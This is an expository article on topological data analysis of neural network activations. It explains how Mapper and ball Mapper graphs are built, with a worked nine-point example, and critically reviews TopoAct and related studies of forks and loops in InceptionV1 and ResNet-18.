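# Topological data analysis and Mapper graphs of neural network activations

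## Activations, scatter maps and the shape of data

Topological data analysis is a branch of computational mathematics that describes the shape of a set of data points, such as how many separate pieces it has, where it forks, and whether it closes into a ring. Since about 2017, researchers have used it to study neural networks, the programs behind modern image recognition and language processing. A neural network learns from examples rather than from written rules, and reading its millions of internal settings one by one explains little about how it tells a photograph of a horse from one of a deer. But researchers can record the numbers a network computes on the way to its answer for thousands of inputs, and look at how the results lie in relation to one another.

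Researchers in this area ask how a trained network arranges its inputs and which groups of inputs overlap. Horses and deer may form two distinct groups inside the network, or a single group with no clear boundary between them, in which case one would expect the network to confuse some of them. Rathore, Chalapathi and colleagues (2019) phrase the question as "What is the shape of the activation space?" in *TopoAct*, a paper on an interactive program for exploring such groups.

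### Layers and activation vectors

A neural network computes in stages, and each stage is a layer. A layer takes in a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, and passes each sum through a simple non-linear function. In the notation of Ballester, Casacuberta and Escalera (2023), in *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis*, slightly simplified, layer $l$ computes

$$a^{(l)} = \varphi\left(W^{(l)} a^{(l-1)} + b^{(l)}\right)$$

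where $a^{(l-1)}$ is the output of the layer before, $W^{(l)}$ and $b^{(l)}$ are the weights and biases that training has set, and $\varphi$ is the non-linear function. Once training is over the weights stay fixed, so a given input always produces the same list $a^{(l)}$. That list is the activation vector of the input at layer $l$. Each entry is the output of one unit, or neuron.

For each input, a layer with 512 neurons gives a vector of 512 numbers, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a 512-dimensional space. The distance between two points is calculated as it is in two dimensions, by taking the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their coordinates. The points from many inputs form a point cloud. Carlsson (2009), in *Topology and Data*, defines a point cloud as a finite set of points with a distance function, and thinks of it as a sample, perhaps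 a noisy one, from some underlying geometric object. The aim is to learn about that object, though the sample may misrepresent it.

There is more than one way to collect the vectors, particularly for images. Most of the image classifiers in this literature are convolutional networks, which apply the same neurons to every small patch of the picture. A convolutional layer therefore outputs a block of numbers, with $c$ values (one for each neuron, or channel) at each of $n \times m$ positions. One option is to unroll the entire block into one long vector for each image. Goldfarb (2018), in *Understanding Deep Neural Networks Using Topological Data Analysis*, did roughly this with the image classifier VGG16 and got more than 100,000 numbers for each of 5,000 photographs of cats and dogs.

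The more common option is to keep the patches apart, so that each point represents one patch and has only $c$ coordinates. Rathore and colleagues did this with InceptionV1, which won the 2014 ImageNet image classification competition. At one of its middle layers, every image yields a 14 × 14 grid of patches. They picked one patch at random from each of 300,000 images, excluding the edges, where boundary effects distort the values. In *Experimental Observations of the Topology of Convolutional Neural Network Activations*, Purvine, Brown and colleagues (2022) tried keeping all the patches, only the patch with the longest vector, or, separately, only those that cover mostly foreground or mostly background.

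The points in the cloud represent different things under each rule. A random patch from a photograph of a dog may show only grass, but its point is still labelled "dog". Unrolling the block avoids this problem, but a dog on the left of the frame then gives a quite different vector from the same dog on the right.

Language models are simpler in this respect. They process text as a sequence of tokens (words, numbers, punctuation marks or fragments of words), and every layer produces one vector per token. Rathore and colleagues ran 4,780 sentences through BERT, a language model with 12 layers of 768 neurons, and collected a vector for each of 81,857 tokens at every layer. BERT computes each vector from the whole sentence, so the word "water" has a different vector in a recipe than in a passage about the sea.

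### Flattening the cloud

Researchers usually view a point cloud by flattening it into a scatter map, a two-dimensional picture with one dot per point. Three methods produce most of the scatter maps in this field.

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the oldest and simplest of these methods. It finds the direction along which the cloud is most spread out, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread, and plots every point by its position along those two. PCA chooses these directions using only the covariance matrix, which records how each pair of coordinates varies together. *The topology of representational geometry* points out that a round cluster has nearly the same covariance matrix as the same cluster with a small hole in its centre. In many dimensions, PCA therefore does not favour a view that shows the hole.

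t-SNE gives up on a single viewing angle and concentrates on neighbours. For each point it converts the distances to all other points into probabilities, high for close points and almost zero for remote ones. A setting called perplexity fixes roughly how many neighbours count. The method then places the points on a plane and shifts them step by step until probabilities computed from the flat distances agree with the original ones as well as they can. The penalty for pulling true neighbours apart is heavy, and the penalty for putting strangers side by side is light. Small neighbourhoods therefore tend to survive the flattening, while the gaps between distant clusters mean little.

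UMAP builds a graph by linking each point to a fixed number of its nearest neighbours, giving closer links more weight. It then lays the graph out on a plane, with linked points attracting and unlinked points repelling one another. The user chooses the number of neighbours and how tightly points may pack on the plane. Rathore and colleagues concede that the graph roughly describes the cloud's shape in the original space, but they argue that it keeps only the connections within small patches and does not bring out branches or loops.

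A scatter map of a million dots is hard to read, and the dots do not show what the network responded to. The activation atlas, which Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) presented in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, replaces the dots with a grid of small synthetic pictures. They fed one million ImageNet photographs to InceptionV1, took the activation vector of one random patch from each, and projected the vectors into two dimensions with UMAP or t-SNE. They then drew a grid over the map and averaged the vectors whose points fell in the same cell. To make each picture, they started from noise and optimised the image until the network's response to it resembled the cell's average vector. In the atlas of one middle layer, animal heads fill the top left corner. Below them come fur, then legs and feet, then bare ground, then sand, which gradually gives way to beaches and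 open water.

Carter and colleagues also used the atlas to make predictions they could test. One picture in it seemed to represent both the stitching on a baseball and the teeth and pink mouth of a shark. When they pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, the network's answer changed to "great white shark". In tests of ten such patches, with 1,000 images for each class in question, the network gave the intended wrong answer about 40% of the time. This is decent evidence that a flat map can reveal something real about a network, but they tested only one network and found no such patch for many of the pairs of classes they compared.

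Carter and colleagues acknowledged that the settings of UMAP or t-SNE can change the layout a great deal, that the grid size is as arbitrary as the width of the bars in a histogram, and that atlases of two layers do not line up. The path from sand to water is smooth on the flat map, but they did not know what course it takes in the original space. Rathore and colleagues started from a problem with the averaging. If the flattening has put unrelated vectors into the same cell, their average describes nothing that the network computed. They therefore grouped the vectors in the full space before drawing the picture.

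### Pieces, branches and loops

A method that works in the full space needs a way to describe shape that does not depend on seeing it. Topology provides this by studying the properties an object keeps when it is stretched, bent or twisted without tearing or gluing. *Topological data analysis in biomedicine* (Skaf and Laubenbacher, 2022) uses the standard example of a coffee cup. Deforming the cup keeps nearby points close together, but snapping off the handle separates neighbouring points and makes a different object.

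The simplest property of this kind is the number of separate pieces. An archipelago has as many pieces as it has islands, whatever their size or shape, and no one can walk between them. In a point cloud of activations, a separate piece would be a group of inputs with no intermediate cases linking it to the rest.

A loop is a path that goes around a gap and returns to its start, like a ring road around a lake. In Carlsson's example, the capital letter "A" contains one loop and "B" contains two, in any typeface. Loops tend to appear in data when something varies in a cycle. For example, photographs of a chair on a turntable change a little with each degree of rotation, and after 360 degrees the photograph matches the first one.

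Data can branch, like a road at a fork. Carlsson gives the example of a Stanford study from the 1970s that recorded six measurements for each of 145 people. The resulting point cloud has a dense core of people with normal or near-normal health and two arms, each made up of patients with one of the two forms of diabetes. Sorting the patients into three separate groups would have recovered the groups but lost the fact that both diseases shade off gradually from the healthy state, in different directions. People hope to get this sort of information from a network's activations.

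Branches are harder to detect than pieces and loops. The letters "Y" and "I" are each a single piece with no loop, so a method that only counts pieces and holes, which in this field is persistent homology, gives the same result for both. Mapper draws a graph that can show a fork directly, so nearly all the claims about branches in neural networks rest on Mapper.

Ignoring stretching is useful here because the layers of one network can have very different scales. When Rathore and colleagues estimated how far apart neighbouring points typically lie in InceptionV1, they settled on a distance of 1,750 for one middle layer and 260 for the last. A description that depended on absolute size would mostly reflect that difference in scale. But a finite point cloud is strictly a set of isolated points, with as many pieces as points and no loops. It has a shape only once someone decides which points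 count as connected, and that decision still depends on distance. Mapper and persistent homology are two ways of making it.

### From patient data to neural networks

Mathematicians worked out persistent homology around 2000. The method joins points that lie within some distance of each other, increases that distance, and records when each piece or hole appears and disappears, so no one has to pick a single correct distance. The survey *Barcodes* (Ghrist, 2008) introduced it to a wider mathematical audience. By then, it already had a prominent application to small patches of natural photographs. In 2007, Gurjeet Singh, Facundo Mémoli and Gunnar Carlsson published Mapper, an algorithm that cuts a point cloud into overlapping slices, clusters the points within each slice, and links clusters that share points. The company Ayasdi sold a commercial version, and over the next decade researchers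 used Mapper on tumours, brain scans and basketball players' statistics.

Researchers later applied these methods to neural networks, and the first attempts studied different things. In *Adversary Detection in Neural Networks via Persistent Homology*, Gebhart and Schrater (2017) applied persistent homology to the graph of connections that an input activates in a network, to detect images deliberately altered to cause errors. In *Topological Approaches to Deep Learning*, Carlsson and Brüel Gabrielsson (2018) ran Mapper on the weights, which describe the network itself rather than its response to any particular image.

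Goldfarb, an intern at a US Air Force laboratory, used Ayasdi's software on activations in November 2018. In the graph of cat and dog photographs, one region of poor accuracy contained photographs of cougars and panthers in cages, which VGG16 had labelled as chimpanzees and other apes. Goldfarb guessed that the training photographs had included many chimpanzees in zoos. A heat map of one cougar picture showed the strongest activations on the bars of the cage, which fits the guess, but Goldfarb did not check the training set.

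TopoAct followed about a year later and made the approach better known. According to its acknowledgements, the project began with a Twitter message that Chris Olah, a co-creator of the activation atlas, posted on 7 March 2019, the day after the atlas came out. Purvine and colleagues then extended the method with their other ways of choosing patches and scores for how much the classes mix.

In *Topology of deep neural networks*, Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim (2020) used persistent homology to count the pieces and holes in a point cloud at each layer of a network, which to their knowledge nobody had done before. The counts fell toward the output, and they concluded that a network's main role is to simplify the topology of its data. According to Ballester and colleagues, Wheeler, Bouza and Bubenik repeated the analysis in 2021 with a different measure of complexity and found that it could rise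 as well as fall from one layer to the next. *A Quotient Homology Theory of Representation in Neural Networks* (2025) reports reproducing the original rapid decline, but attributes much of it to layers that twist the data until holes only seem to have closed. It reports that the true topology changes far more gradually.

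## How a Mapper graph is built from activations

Mapper divides a point cloud into overlapping slices using a single number for each point, called the lens value, such as the length of its activation vector. Within each slice, it clusters the points by their distances in the full space of hundreds of dimensions. Each cluster becomes a node of the graph, and an edge connects two clusters that share points. A program flattens the graph only when drawing it.

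### A worked example with nine points

A reader can do the whole procedure by hand for the points (1,0), (2,0), (3,0), (4,1), (5,2), (6,3), (4,−1), (5,−2) and (6,−3). The first three form a stem. Two arms extend from (3,0), one upward and one downward.

The lens in this example is distance from the origin, $\sqrt{x^2+y^2}$. Its values are 1, 2 and 3 along the stem and about 4.12, 5.39 and 6.71 along each arm. The arms are symmetric, so the lens alone does not distinguish a point on the upper arm from its mirror image on the lower arm.

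The cover has three slightly overlapping intervals: [0.5, 3.2], [2.8, 5.6] and [5.2, 7]. Each point goes into the slice for every interval that contains its lens value, so a point whose lens value falls in an overlap goes into two slices. Within a slice, Mapper links any two points that are at most 1.5 apart and treats each linked group as a cluster.

| Interval | Points in the slice | Clusters |
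|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 3.2 | (1,0), (2,0), (3,0) | A: all three |
| 2.8 to 5.6 | (3,0), (4,1), (5,2), (4,−1), (5,−2) | B: all five |
| 5.2 to 7 | (5,2), (6,3), (5,−2), (6,−3) | C: (5,2), (6,3); D: (5,−2), (6,−3) |

In the middle slice, (4,1) and (4,−1) are 2 apart, too far to be linked directly. But both are about 1.41 from (3,0), close enough to link to it, so the five points form one cluster. The last slice does not contain (3,0) or any other point that links the arms, so it splits into two clusters.

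The four clusters are the nodes, and an edge joins two clusters that share a point. A and B share (3,0), B and C share (5,2), and B and D share (5,−2). C and D share no points. The graph has three edges and looks like a Y, with B as its branching node. All three edges come from points where the intervals overlap. If the intervals did not overlap, each point would belong to a single cluster and the graph would have no edges.

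### The formal definition

Let $X \subset \mathbb{R}^d$ be the point cloud and $f: X \to \mathbb{R}$ the lens. The cover is a finite set of intervals $V_1, \dots, V_n$ that together contain every lens value. For each interval, $f^{-1}(V_j)$ is the set of points whose lens value lies in $V_j$. Mathematicians call this step pulling the cover back to $X$. A clustering method divides each of these sets into clusters, and $\mathcal{U} = \{U_1, \dots, U_m\}$ is the collection of all the clusters from all the slices. The Mapper graph, as Rathore and colleagues define it, is the one-dimensional nerve of $\mathcal{U}$, the graph with

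$$\text{nodes } 1, \dots, m \quad \text{and an edge } \{i, j\} \text{ whenever } U_i \cap U_j \neq \emptyset.$$

The full nerve also contains a filled triangle wherever three clusters share a point, and higher-dimensional pieces where four or more do. "One-dimensional" means that the construction stops at edges. With a single lens, this usually omits nothing, because no three clusters can share a point if neighbouring intervals overlap by less than half their length. In that case, no point lies in three slices.

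Mapper imitates an older construction called the Reeb graph, which Georges Reeb described in 1946. Dłotko (2019) explains the connection in *Ball mapper*. On a continuous shape, the points where the lens has a particular value form one or more connected pieces. Shrinking each piece to a single point, for every value, gives the Reeb graph. For an upright ring with height as the lens, there is one piece at the bottom, one at the top, and two at every height in between, so the Reeb graph is a loop.

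This method fails on a finite sample because almost no two activation vectors have the same lens value. Mapper therefore replaces the single value with an interval, and the connected piece with a cluster. Both replacements require settings that the Reeb graph does not need. *When Annotators Disagree, Topology Explains* (2025), which applies Mapper to numerical representations of text, lists the lens, the cover and the clustering method as the choices that determine the output.

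### Vector length as the lens

The first step, before any of these choices, is to choose the vectors. For InceptionV1, Rathore and colleagues used random patches from 300 images in each of 1,000 classes, and the vectors had 256 to 1,024 coordinates, depending on the layer.

Their lens was the length of the activation vector, also called its L2 norm:

$$f(a) = \|a\| = \sqrt{a_1^2 + a_2^2 + \dots + a_d^2}$$

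The length is large when many neurons respond or when a few respond very strongly. In *Explainable Mapper*, a system for exploring Mapper graphs of language models, Yan, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026) describe it as a measure of how strongly a token activates the model. A slice therefore contains inputs that activate the layer to a similar degree, whatever they depict. Vectors of equal length can point in unrelated directions, and the clustering step has to separate them.

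The main argument for this lens is its results in earlier Mapper studies. Yan and colleagues make this argument, as do Meduri, Hu and colleagues in *Mapping Chemical Space*, which applies Mapper to a neural network's representations of molecules, and Yan, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026) in *TopoAlign*, which presents a tool for comparing Mapper graphs. Bei Wang of the University of Utah co-wrote all three papers and the one on TopoAct, so they reflect one group's experience more than independent confirmation. Rathore and colleagues themselves describe choosing a lens by anything firmer than rules of thumb as an open problem.

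Using vector length as the lens could also fail in spaces with very many dimensions, where the lengths of random vectors tend to bunch around one value. A nearly constant lens cannot divide the data into slices. Rathore and colleagues checked for this by plotting the lengths at every layer. They found bell-shaped distributions with long tails and judged the spread reasonably large.

The lens also determines which shapes the graph can show. If we slice the nine points above by their vertical coordinate, with intervals [−3.2, −0.8], [−1.2, 1.2] and [0.8, 3.2], the middle slice contains the whole stem and the first point of each arm, so the graph is a chain of three nodes with no fork. If we instead use vector length as the lens for a ring centred on the origin, the points all have about the same length, so each slice contains a complete ring, which forms a single cluster. The graph is then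 a chain or a single node with no loop, however many slices there are.

Other lenses include density, which measures how crowded a point's surroundings are, and eccentricity, which measures how far the point lies from the rest of the cloud. An analyst who cares most about a classifier's answers can use the probability it assigns to a class. Researchers studying the shapes of physical objects have used height, curvature and distance along the surface, but the last two require a surface, which a cloud of activation vectors may not have.

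### Dividing the range into intervals

The usual cover has $n$ intervals of equal length, each overlapping the next by a fraction $p$ of that length. If the lens values span a range $R$, the length of each interval is

$$L = \frac{R}{n - (n-1)p}$$

Four intervals that cover the range from 0 to 1 with 20% overlap each have length 5/17 and start at 0, 4/17, 8/17 and 12/17. *A novel method for subgroup discovery in precision medicine* uses this length as an illustration.

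Rathore and colleagues used 70 intervals on InceptionV1 and between 40 and 100 for their examples from other networks. On InceptionV1, they tried overlaps of 20, 30 and 50%. By the formula, each of the 70 intervals spans about 2% of the range of lengths at 30% overlap. The share of the range that lies in two intervals is larger than the overlap setting: about a quarter at 20%, about 42% at 30%, and nearly all of it at 50%. At 50%, almost every point that the clustering keeps can therefore help to form an edge.

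When lengths follow a bell-shaped distribution, equal intervals near the middle contain many points and those in the tails contain very few. Rathore and colleagues report that some of their clusters contained a handful of vectors and others thousands, with large overlaps between neighbouring clusters. The three most common classes in such a large cluster may poorly represent the rest of it. The branches and loops they chose to describe consist of relatively small clusters.

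They suggest that the best remedy is an adaptive cover, which uses narrow intervals where points are plentiful and wide ones where they are scarce, so that each slice holds about the same number, but they left this for future work. Chalapathi, one of TopoAct's developers, used the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria to choose the cover in a 2021 thesis, *Adaptive Covers of the Mapper Graph using Information Theory*. These standard statistical scores weigh how well a model fits the data against how complicated it is. Ge (2024) describes D-Mapper, which fits a probability model to the data and uses it to place the intervals. Equal intervals have remained common. Meduri and colleagues (2026), for example, set theirs by hand, using 100 intervals with 50% overlap for two million molecules.

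### DBSCAN and the elbow rule

The nine-point example linked every pair of points within a fixed distance. On real data, this rule can join two dense groups through a thin trail of stray points. DBSCAN, the clustering method used in most Mapper work on activations, also takes density into account. It has two parameters, a radius ε and a minimum number of points, minPts. A point with at least minPts points within ε of it is a core point. Core points within ε of one another belong to the same cluster, as do other points within ε of a core point. DBSCAN marks the remaining points as outliers, which belong to no cluster.

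The graph leaves out the outliers, so it may not cover all the data. In the nine-point example, with ε = 1.5 and minPts = 3 (counting the point itself), no point in the last slice has enough neighbours. Clusters C and D disappear, and the Y shrinks to two nodes and one edge. With minPts = 5, the value in TopoAct, the graph would be empty. Five is a low threshold for a slice of several thousand vectors, but it will still remove rare inputs that resemble few others. Yan and colleagues set minPts to 3 by default.

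The radius ε is harder to set because typical distances vary so much from layer to layer. The elbow rule estimates it from the distance between each point in the layer and its fifth-nearest neighbour. When these distances are sorted from smallest to largest and plotted, the curve usually rises gently for the many points in dense regions and then turns sharply upward for the isolated ones. The distance at this bend, or elbow, becomes ε, so most points have at least five neighbours within the radius and the isolated ones have fewer. When the curve bends gradually, the person or program choosing the elbow has some leeway.

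Rathore and colleagues used this rule to set ε to 1,750 for the third of nine layers in InceptionV1 and to 260 for the last. They also built graphs with ε fixed at 1,000 for every layer, which they estimated from the distances at the middle layer. That is almost four times the elbow value for the last layer and just over half the value for the third. Too large a radius tends to merge all the points in a slice into one cluster, while too small a radius discards many points as outliers. The fixed radius therefore probably makes the layers look more different than they are, so the elbow values are safer for comparing layers.

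### What TopoAct's graphs cost to compute

Rathore and colleagues published 54 graphs of InceptionV1, one for each combination of nine layers, three overlaps and two rules for ε. They used a version of the open-source program KeplerMapper that they had modified to handle so many points. On servers with 128 to 256 processor cores and 504 to 1,024 gigabytes of memory, building a graph took about 15 minutes for the layer with 256 neurons and 25 to 30 minutes for the one with 1,024. Estimating ε took only about five minutes per layer on a four-core workstation with 8 gigabytes of memory, because they used an approximate search for nearest neighbours.

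Synthesising the images took longer than building the graphs. Synthesising an image for each of the 300,000 vectors took about 8 hours on a graphics processor, and synthesising one for each node's average vector took another 2.5 to 6 hours per graph. Someone who wants only the graph, labelled with class names and example photographs, can skip both steps.

### Ball Mapper

Dłotko observed that the lens, the intervals and the clustering method together serve to produce overlapping groups of points. His alternative, ball Mapper, produces the groups directly and needs only a radius ε. The program takes the first point in the data and draws a ball of radius ε around it. It then moves to the first point that no ball covers yet, draws another ball there, and continues until every point lies in at least one ball. Each ball is a node, and an edge joins two balls that share a data point.

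With ε = 1.5 and the nine points in the order given above, the balls are centred on (1,0), (3,0), (5,2) and (5,−2). The ball around (3,0) shares one point with each of the other three, and those three share no points with one another. The graph is again a Y with four nodes and three edges, but building it required no lens.

But the result depends on the order of the data. If the program starts at (2,0), it needs five balls, and three of them contain the point (3,0). Each pair of these three balls gets an edge, so the graph has a triangle where the fork should be, which adds a loop that the data does not have. The full nerve would fill in the triangle and remove the loop, but ball Mapper keeps only nodes and edges. *A Three Axis Evaluation Framework for Mapper Algorithms* (2026) warns that the number of loops in a ball Mapper graph mainly reflects how densely the balls cover the data, and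 recommends the graph as a geometric baseline to compare with ordinary Mapper. *Exact and Approximate Range Queries in Ball Mapper* (2026) likewise treats the graph as a descriptive summary, with no guarantee that it recovers the true shape.

Dłotko also worked out how the two kinds of graph relate. If nearby points always have similar lens values and the intervals are wide enough, points in the same ball or in overlapping balls should end up in the same Mapper node or in adjacent ones. Vector length meets the condition on the lens because the lengths of two vectors never differ by more than the distance between them. The guarantee is weaker in the other direction, since two points in the same Mapper node are connected in the ball Mapper graph but may be many steps apart. Ball Mapper thus tends to give a larger, more detailed graph that is harder to read, and Dłotko proposes it as a companion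 to Mapper.

The number of neighbours per ball also gives an upper limit on the local dimension of the data. It is only an upper limit because unlucky placement of the balls can raise the count. On a flat two-dimensional sheet, a ball in the interior typically has six or seven neighbours. Dłotko sampled 10,000 points from cubes of 2 to 10 dimensions, repeated this 1,000 times, and found that the average number of neighbours differed clearly between dimensions.

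Ball Mapper's main computation is measuring the distance from every ball's centre to every point, which is moderate unless ε is so small that nearly every point needs its own ball. Yan and colleagues tried ball Mapper on the last layer of a BERT model they had fine-tuned to classify the roles of prepositions and possessives, using the same ε as for their ordinary Mapper graph. Tokens still mostly grouped by role, but the connections within each group were more tangled. They preferred ordinary Mapper for most of their work, citing its stronger theoretical foundations and longer record in similar studies.

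### Giving the nodes meaning

TopoAct draws each node in proportion to the number of activation vectors it contains and colours it by their average length. The thickness of an edge shows the Jaccard index of the two clusters it connects, which is the number of points they share divided by the number of distinct points in the two combined. In the nine-point example, the index is 1/7 for the edge between A and B and 1/6 for each of the edges to the arms.

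A node's position on the screen carries little information. Drawing programs usually treat edges as springs and make all nodes repel one another until the layout stabilizes, so two nodes can end up side by side without being similar. Meduri and colleagues first place each node at the average t-SNE position of its members, so the initial layout follows the t-SNE scatter plot, and then apply the spring forces to reduce clutter.

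The simplest way to interpret a node is to count the class labels of its members. Clicking on a node in TopoAct shows its three most common classes with their percentages, and up to five example images from each. Meduri and colleagues draw every node as a pie chart of the classes, which makes mixed nodes easy to spot in a graph of 5,104 nodes. When the activations come from random image patches, these counts can mislead, because a patch of grass from an image labelled "dog" still counts as "dog". The example images may show a shared feature that the class names don't mention, such as a person holding the object.

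The third aid is a synthetic picture of what the node's members have in common. TopoAct synthesises it much as the activation atlas does, but from the average vector $v$ of a node instead of a grid cell. It looks for an image to which the network's response $h$ makes

$$\frac{(h \cdot v)^{n+1}}{(\|h\| \, \|v\|)^{n}}$$

as large as possible. The dot product $h \cdot v$ alone would also reward images that excite the network strongly in directions unrelated to $v$. The formula multiplies it by $n$ factors of the cosine of the angle between $h$ and $v$, which favours images whose response points the right way. At each step the program also shifts, rotates or rescales the image slightly at random, so that the result does not depend on an exact arrangement of pixels. Rathore and colleagues admit that some of the pictures remain too abstract to interpret.

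Grouping vectors in the full space avoids the errors that flattening introduces into an activation atlas, but a node's average may still not represent its members. The five points in node B average to (4.2, 0), which lies in the empty gap between the two arms. The same can happen at any branching node. A picture that blends the features of both branches may look like evidence of an input that combines them, when no such input exists. Looking at the node's individual members guards against this mistake.

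In other fields, analysts often colour the nodes by one measured feature at a time, such as blood glucose in a graph of patients. In *Enhancing the interpretability of the mapper algorithm*, Fitzpatrick, Jurek-Loughrey and Dłotko (2026) argue that this takes too long for data with many features and leaves room for subjective oversights. They adapt explainable AI methods to rank features by importance, both within regions of the graph and across the whole graph. They tested the method on five medical datasets and images of handwritten digits, where it identified genes and regions of pixels. Applied to activations, it would rank neurons, which are harder to interpret than genes or pixels unless someone already knows what each neuron responds to.

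When the activations come from a language model, people would have to read hundreds of sentences per node, which is slow, so Yan and colleagues use another language model to interpret the nodes first. Their system's Explanation Agent reads the members of a node and proposes a description. A Verification Agent then alters the examples, obtains new descriptions, and scores how closely they agree with the original. Six experts tried the system. In the 26 episodes analysed, they confirmed its interpretation 19 times, rejected it 3 times, stayed undecided twice, and gave no explicit verdict twice. In about half of the episodes, the experts had no clear interpretation of their own before reading the system's, so some of the confirmations may only mean that the description sounded plausible.

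One expert warned that a high score from the Verification Agent could mislead. He was comparing two groups of tokens related to the word "resource". The system described one group as concerning "abundance or lack" and the other as concerning "scarcity", with a consistency score of 0.92, but he objected that lack and scarcity are nearly the same thing. He had expected the groups to differ by geography, with island countries in one and mainland countries in the other. When he went back to the sentences, he found island countries in both.

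## Mapper graphs of image classifiers

Rathore and colleagues read their graphs of InceptionV1 by moving from node to node and comparing each node's class names, example photographs and synthetic pictures. Neighbouring nodes on a chain usually showed variations on one feature, such as fur of different colours. Where a chain forked, the branches usually showed different features, and the researchers took the fork as a sign that the layer distinguishes two kinds of input. Their lens was vector length, so a fork appears where patches that activate the layer to a similar degree split from one dense group into two.

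### Forks in InceptionV1

The clearest fork between kinds of animal is at layer 5a, the eighth of the nine layers. A branching node of 398 vectors contains birds and dogs, including oystercatchers (a wading bird) and Brittany spaniels. One branch leads to bee eaters, robins and lorikeets, and its synthetic pictures show an eye and a beak in profile, with colours and textures that change along the chain. The other branch leads to dogs, wolves and foxes, and its pictures show eyes and snouts.

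Birds and dogs share a dense cluster in one slice and belong to separate clusters in the slices beyond it. The synthetic picture for the branching node looks like the left profile of a bird merged with the right profile of a dog. This could be a general "animal face" that the layer refines into two types, but the picture is weaker evidence than the cluster membership because the blend may only come from averaging the node's vectors.

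Forks do not always follow class boundaries. At layer 4c, the fifth of the nine, a node of 136 vectors contains only vehicles, such as minibuses, police vans, fire engines and limousines. Both of its branches also contain vehicles, but the pictures along one show dark, round, wheel-like shapes, and those along the other show a texture like tyre tread. Another fork in the same layer separates animal legs from human faces. One would expect such forks because each point represents a small patch rather than a whole photograph.

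Rathore and colleagues also applied PCA to only the vectors in the wheel–tread fork, and the two branches pointed in distinct directions. The branches therefore differ by more than the usual variation within each. Because the check used only vectors from the fork, it could not show how distinct the fork is from the rest of the cloud.

At the last layer, 5b, they looked at two nodes with unusually many neighbours. The nodes around one contained square objects (envelopes, bath towels), round ones (bowls, pasta), pointed ones (ties, hammers) and bottles. Those around the other contained the same four shapes, but from almost completely different classes, such as vests, mashed potato, ladles and whiskey jugs. They suggested that the activation space might repeat its structure in different places, but called the observation speculative. The repetition may be a coincidence, since with 1,000 classes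 it would not be hard to find square and round objects near most large nodes.

All of these examples were selected from a large number of nodes. Rathore and colleagues published six graphs of each layer but described each fork in only one, and they warn that users may adjust the settings until they see what they want. The forks are best treated as hypotheses about how a layer groups its inputs.

### Loops and body parts

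The best-known loop is at layer 4d and has six nodes, all dominated by dogs and foxes. The synthetic picture for the first node shows fur from the body, the second shows fur that may surround a nose, and the third and fourth show ears. The fifth node has no clear body part and contains a wider range of animals, including Siamese cats and hogs. The sixth shows eyes and noses and connects back to the first.

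A six-node loop at layer 5a contains mostly birds. Three of its nodes show faces in left profile, and the other three less clearly show bodies and legs with a feathered texture. One of the body nodes contains leopards and jaguars alongside partridges and ruffed grouse, apparently because their textures are similar.

Rathore and colleagues suggest that branches separate features of different objects, while some loops capture different aspects of the same kind of object. The construction of the graph limits what such a loop can mean. At 30% overlap, only neighbouring intervals share points, so every edge leads one interval up or down in vector length. The six-node loop must therefore have three steps up and three down, so it spans at most four of the 70 intervals, or about 6% of the range of lengths. It consists of two chains that connect the same weaker node to the same stronger one within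 a narrow band of activation strength.

Body parts have no natural cycle, unlike views of a chair on a turntable, and there is no obvious reason for a series that runs from fur to noses to ears to eyes to return to fur. Two groups of dog patches that happen to touch at both ends of a narrow band would produce the same ring. The node contents support the idea that the layer groups patches by body part, but they would support it equally well if the graph had no loop.

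### Horses, deer and the last layer of ResNet-18

To see whether the forks were specific to InceptionV1, Rathore and colleagues also studied ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network with shortcut connections that add the output of one layer to the input of a later one. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour pictures in ten classes, each 32 × 32 pixels, and it classified 93.24% of the test pictures correctly.

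At the last convolutional layer, a node containing both horses and deer splits into a branch of horses and a branch of deer. No earlier layer has such a clear fork between the two classes. Rathore and colleagues conclude that the graphs reveal the layer at which the network first begins to distinguish them. The evidence doesn't establish this, because an earlier layer may already carry the information needed to distinguish horses from deer without producing a fork. DBSCAN will merge two groups of points that lie side by side with no gap between them, even if a flat boundary would separate them almost perfectly.

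A Mapper graph of the same layer with 100 intervals and 40% overlap has a fork between frogs and cats. Rathore and colleagues attribute this fork to the similar postures of the animals in the mixed node. The horse–deer fork comes from a graph with 40 intervals and 20% overlap. *Mapper Interactive* (2020), which presents a general program for drawing Mapper graphs, uses those same settings on this layer and reports a separate branch for each of the ten classes. A PCA scatter map of the same vectors separated the classes poorly, but two linear dimensions are rarely enough to separate ten classes.

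Rathore and colleagues suggest that if such a fork shows two classes separating at some layer but the network still confuses them, an engineer could add training images of those classes or widen the later layers. They did not test either remedy.

### A mixed centre with single-class branches

Purvine and colleagues examined ResNet-18 more systematically in 2022. They used all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, kept vector length as the lens, and divided its range into 40 intervals with 25% overlap. They drew each node as a pie chart of its class labels and compared the graphs of layers 4, 8, 12, 13, 15 and 16.

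The graph of layer 16, the deepest of these, has a central region of mixed nodes with short vectors. Branches extend from this region toward longer vectors, and each branch ends in a single class. The pattern fades gradually in earlier layers. The pattern looks much the same whether the point cloud contains one random patch per picture or every patch, so it does not depend on which patches are sampled.

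Simple geometry would produce some of this pattern whether or not the network is undecided about the inputs in the centre and confident about those at the tips. Two vectors of equal length $r$ at an angle $\theta$ are $2r\sin(\theta/2)$ apart, so at 60 degrees the distance between them equals their length. In the graph of random patches at layer 16, the DBSCAN radius was 8.71, so two vectors of length 5 at that angle are close enough to link directly, while two vectors of length 15 are not. Short vectors will therefore tend to fall into one cluster even when their directions differ as much as those of the long vectors. This makes the mixing in the centre harder to interpret, but the single-class branches are still informative because geometry alone would not sort the long vectors by class.

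Purvine and colleagues also built the graphs from the same 50,000 images used to train the network. The training had included the correct label for every point, so new images might separate less cleanly.

### Foreground and background patches

A random patch often misses the object in the picture. To test whether this hides forks in earlier layers, Purvine and colleagues used an image-processing program to divide each picture into foreground and background. For each patch, they counted the foreground pixels in the region of the picture that influences its vector, and kept either the top patch or the top five. They selected background patches in the same way.

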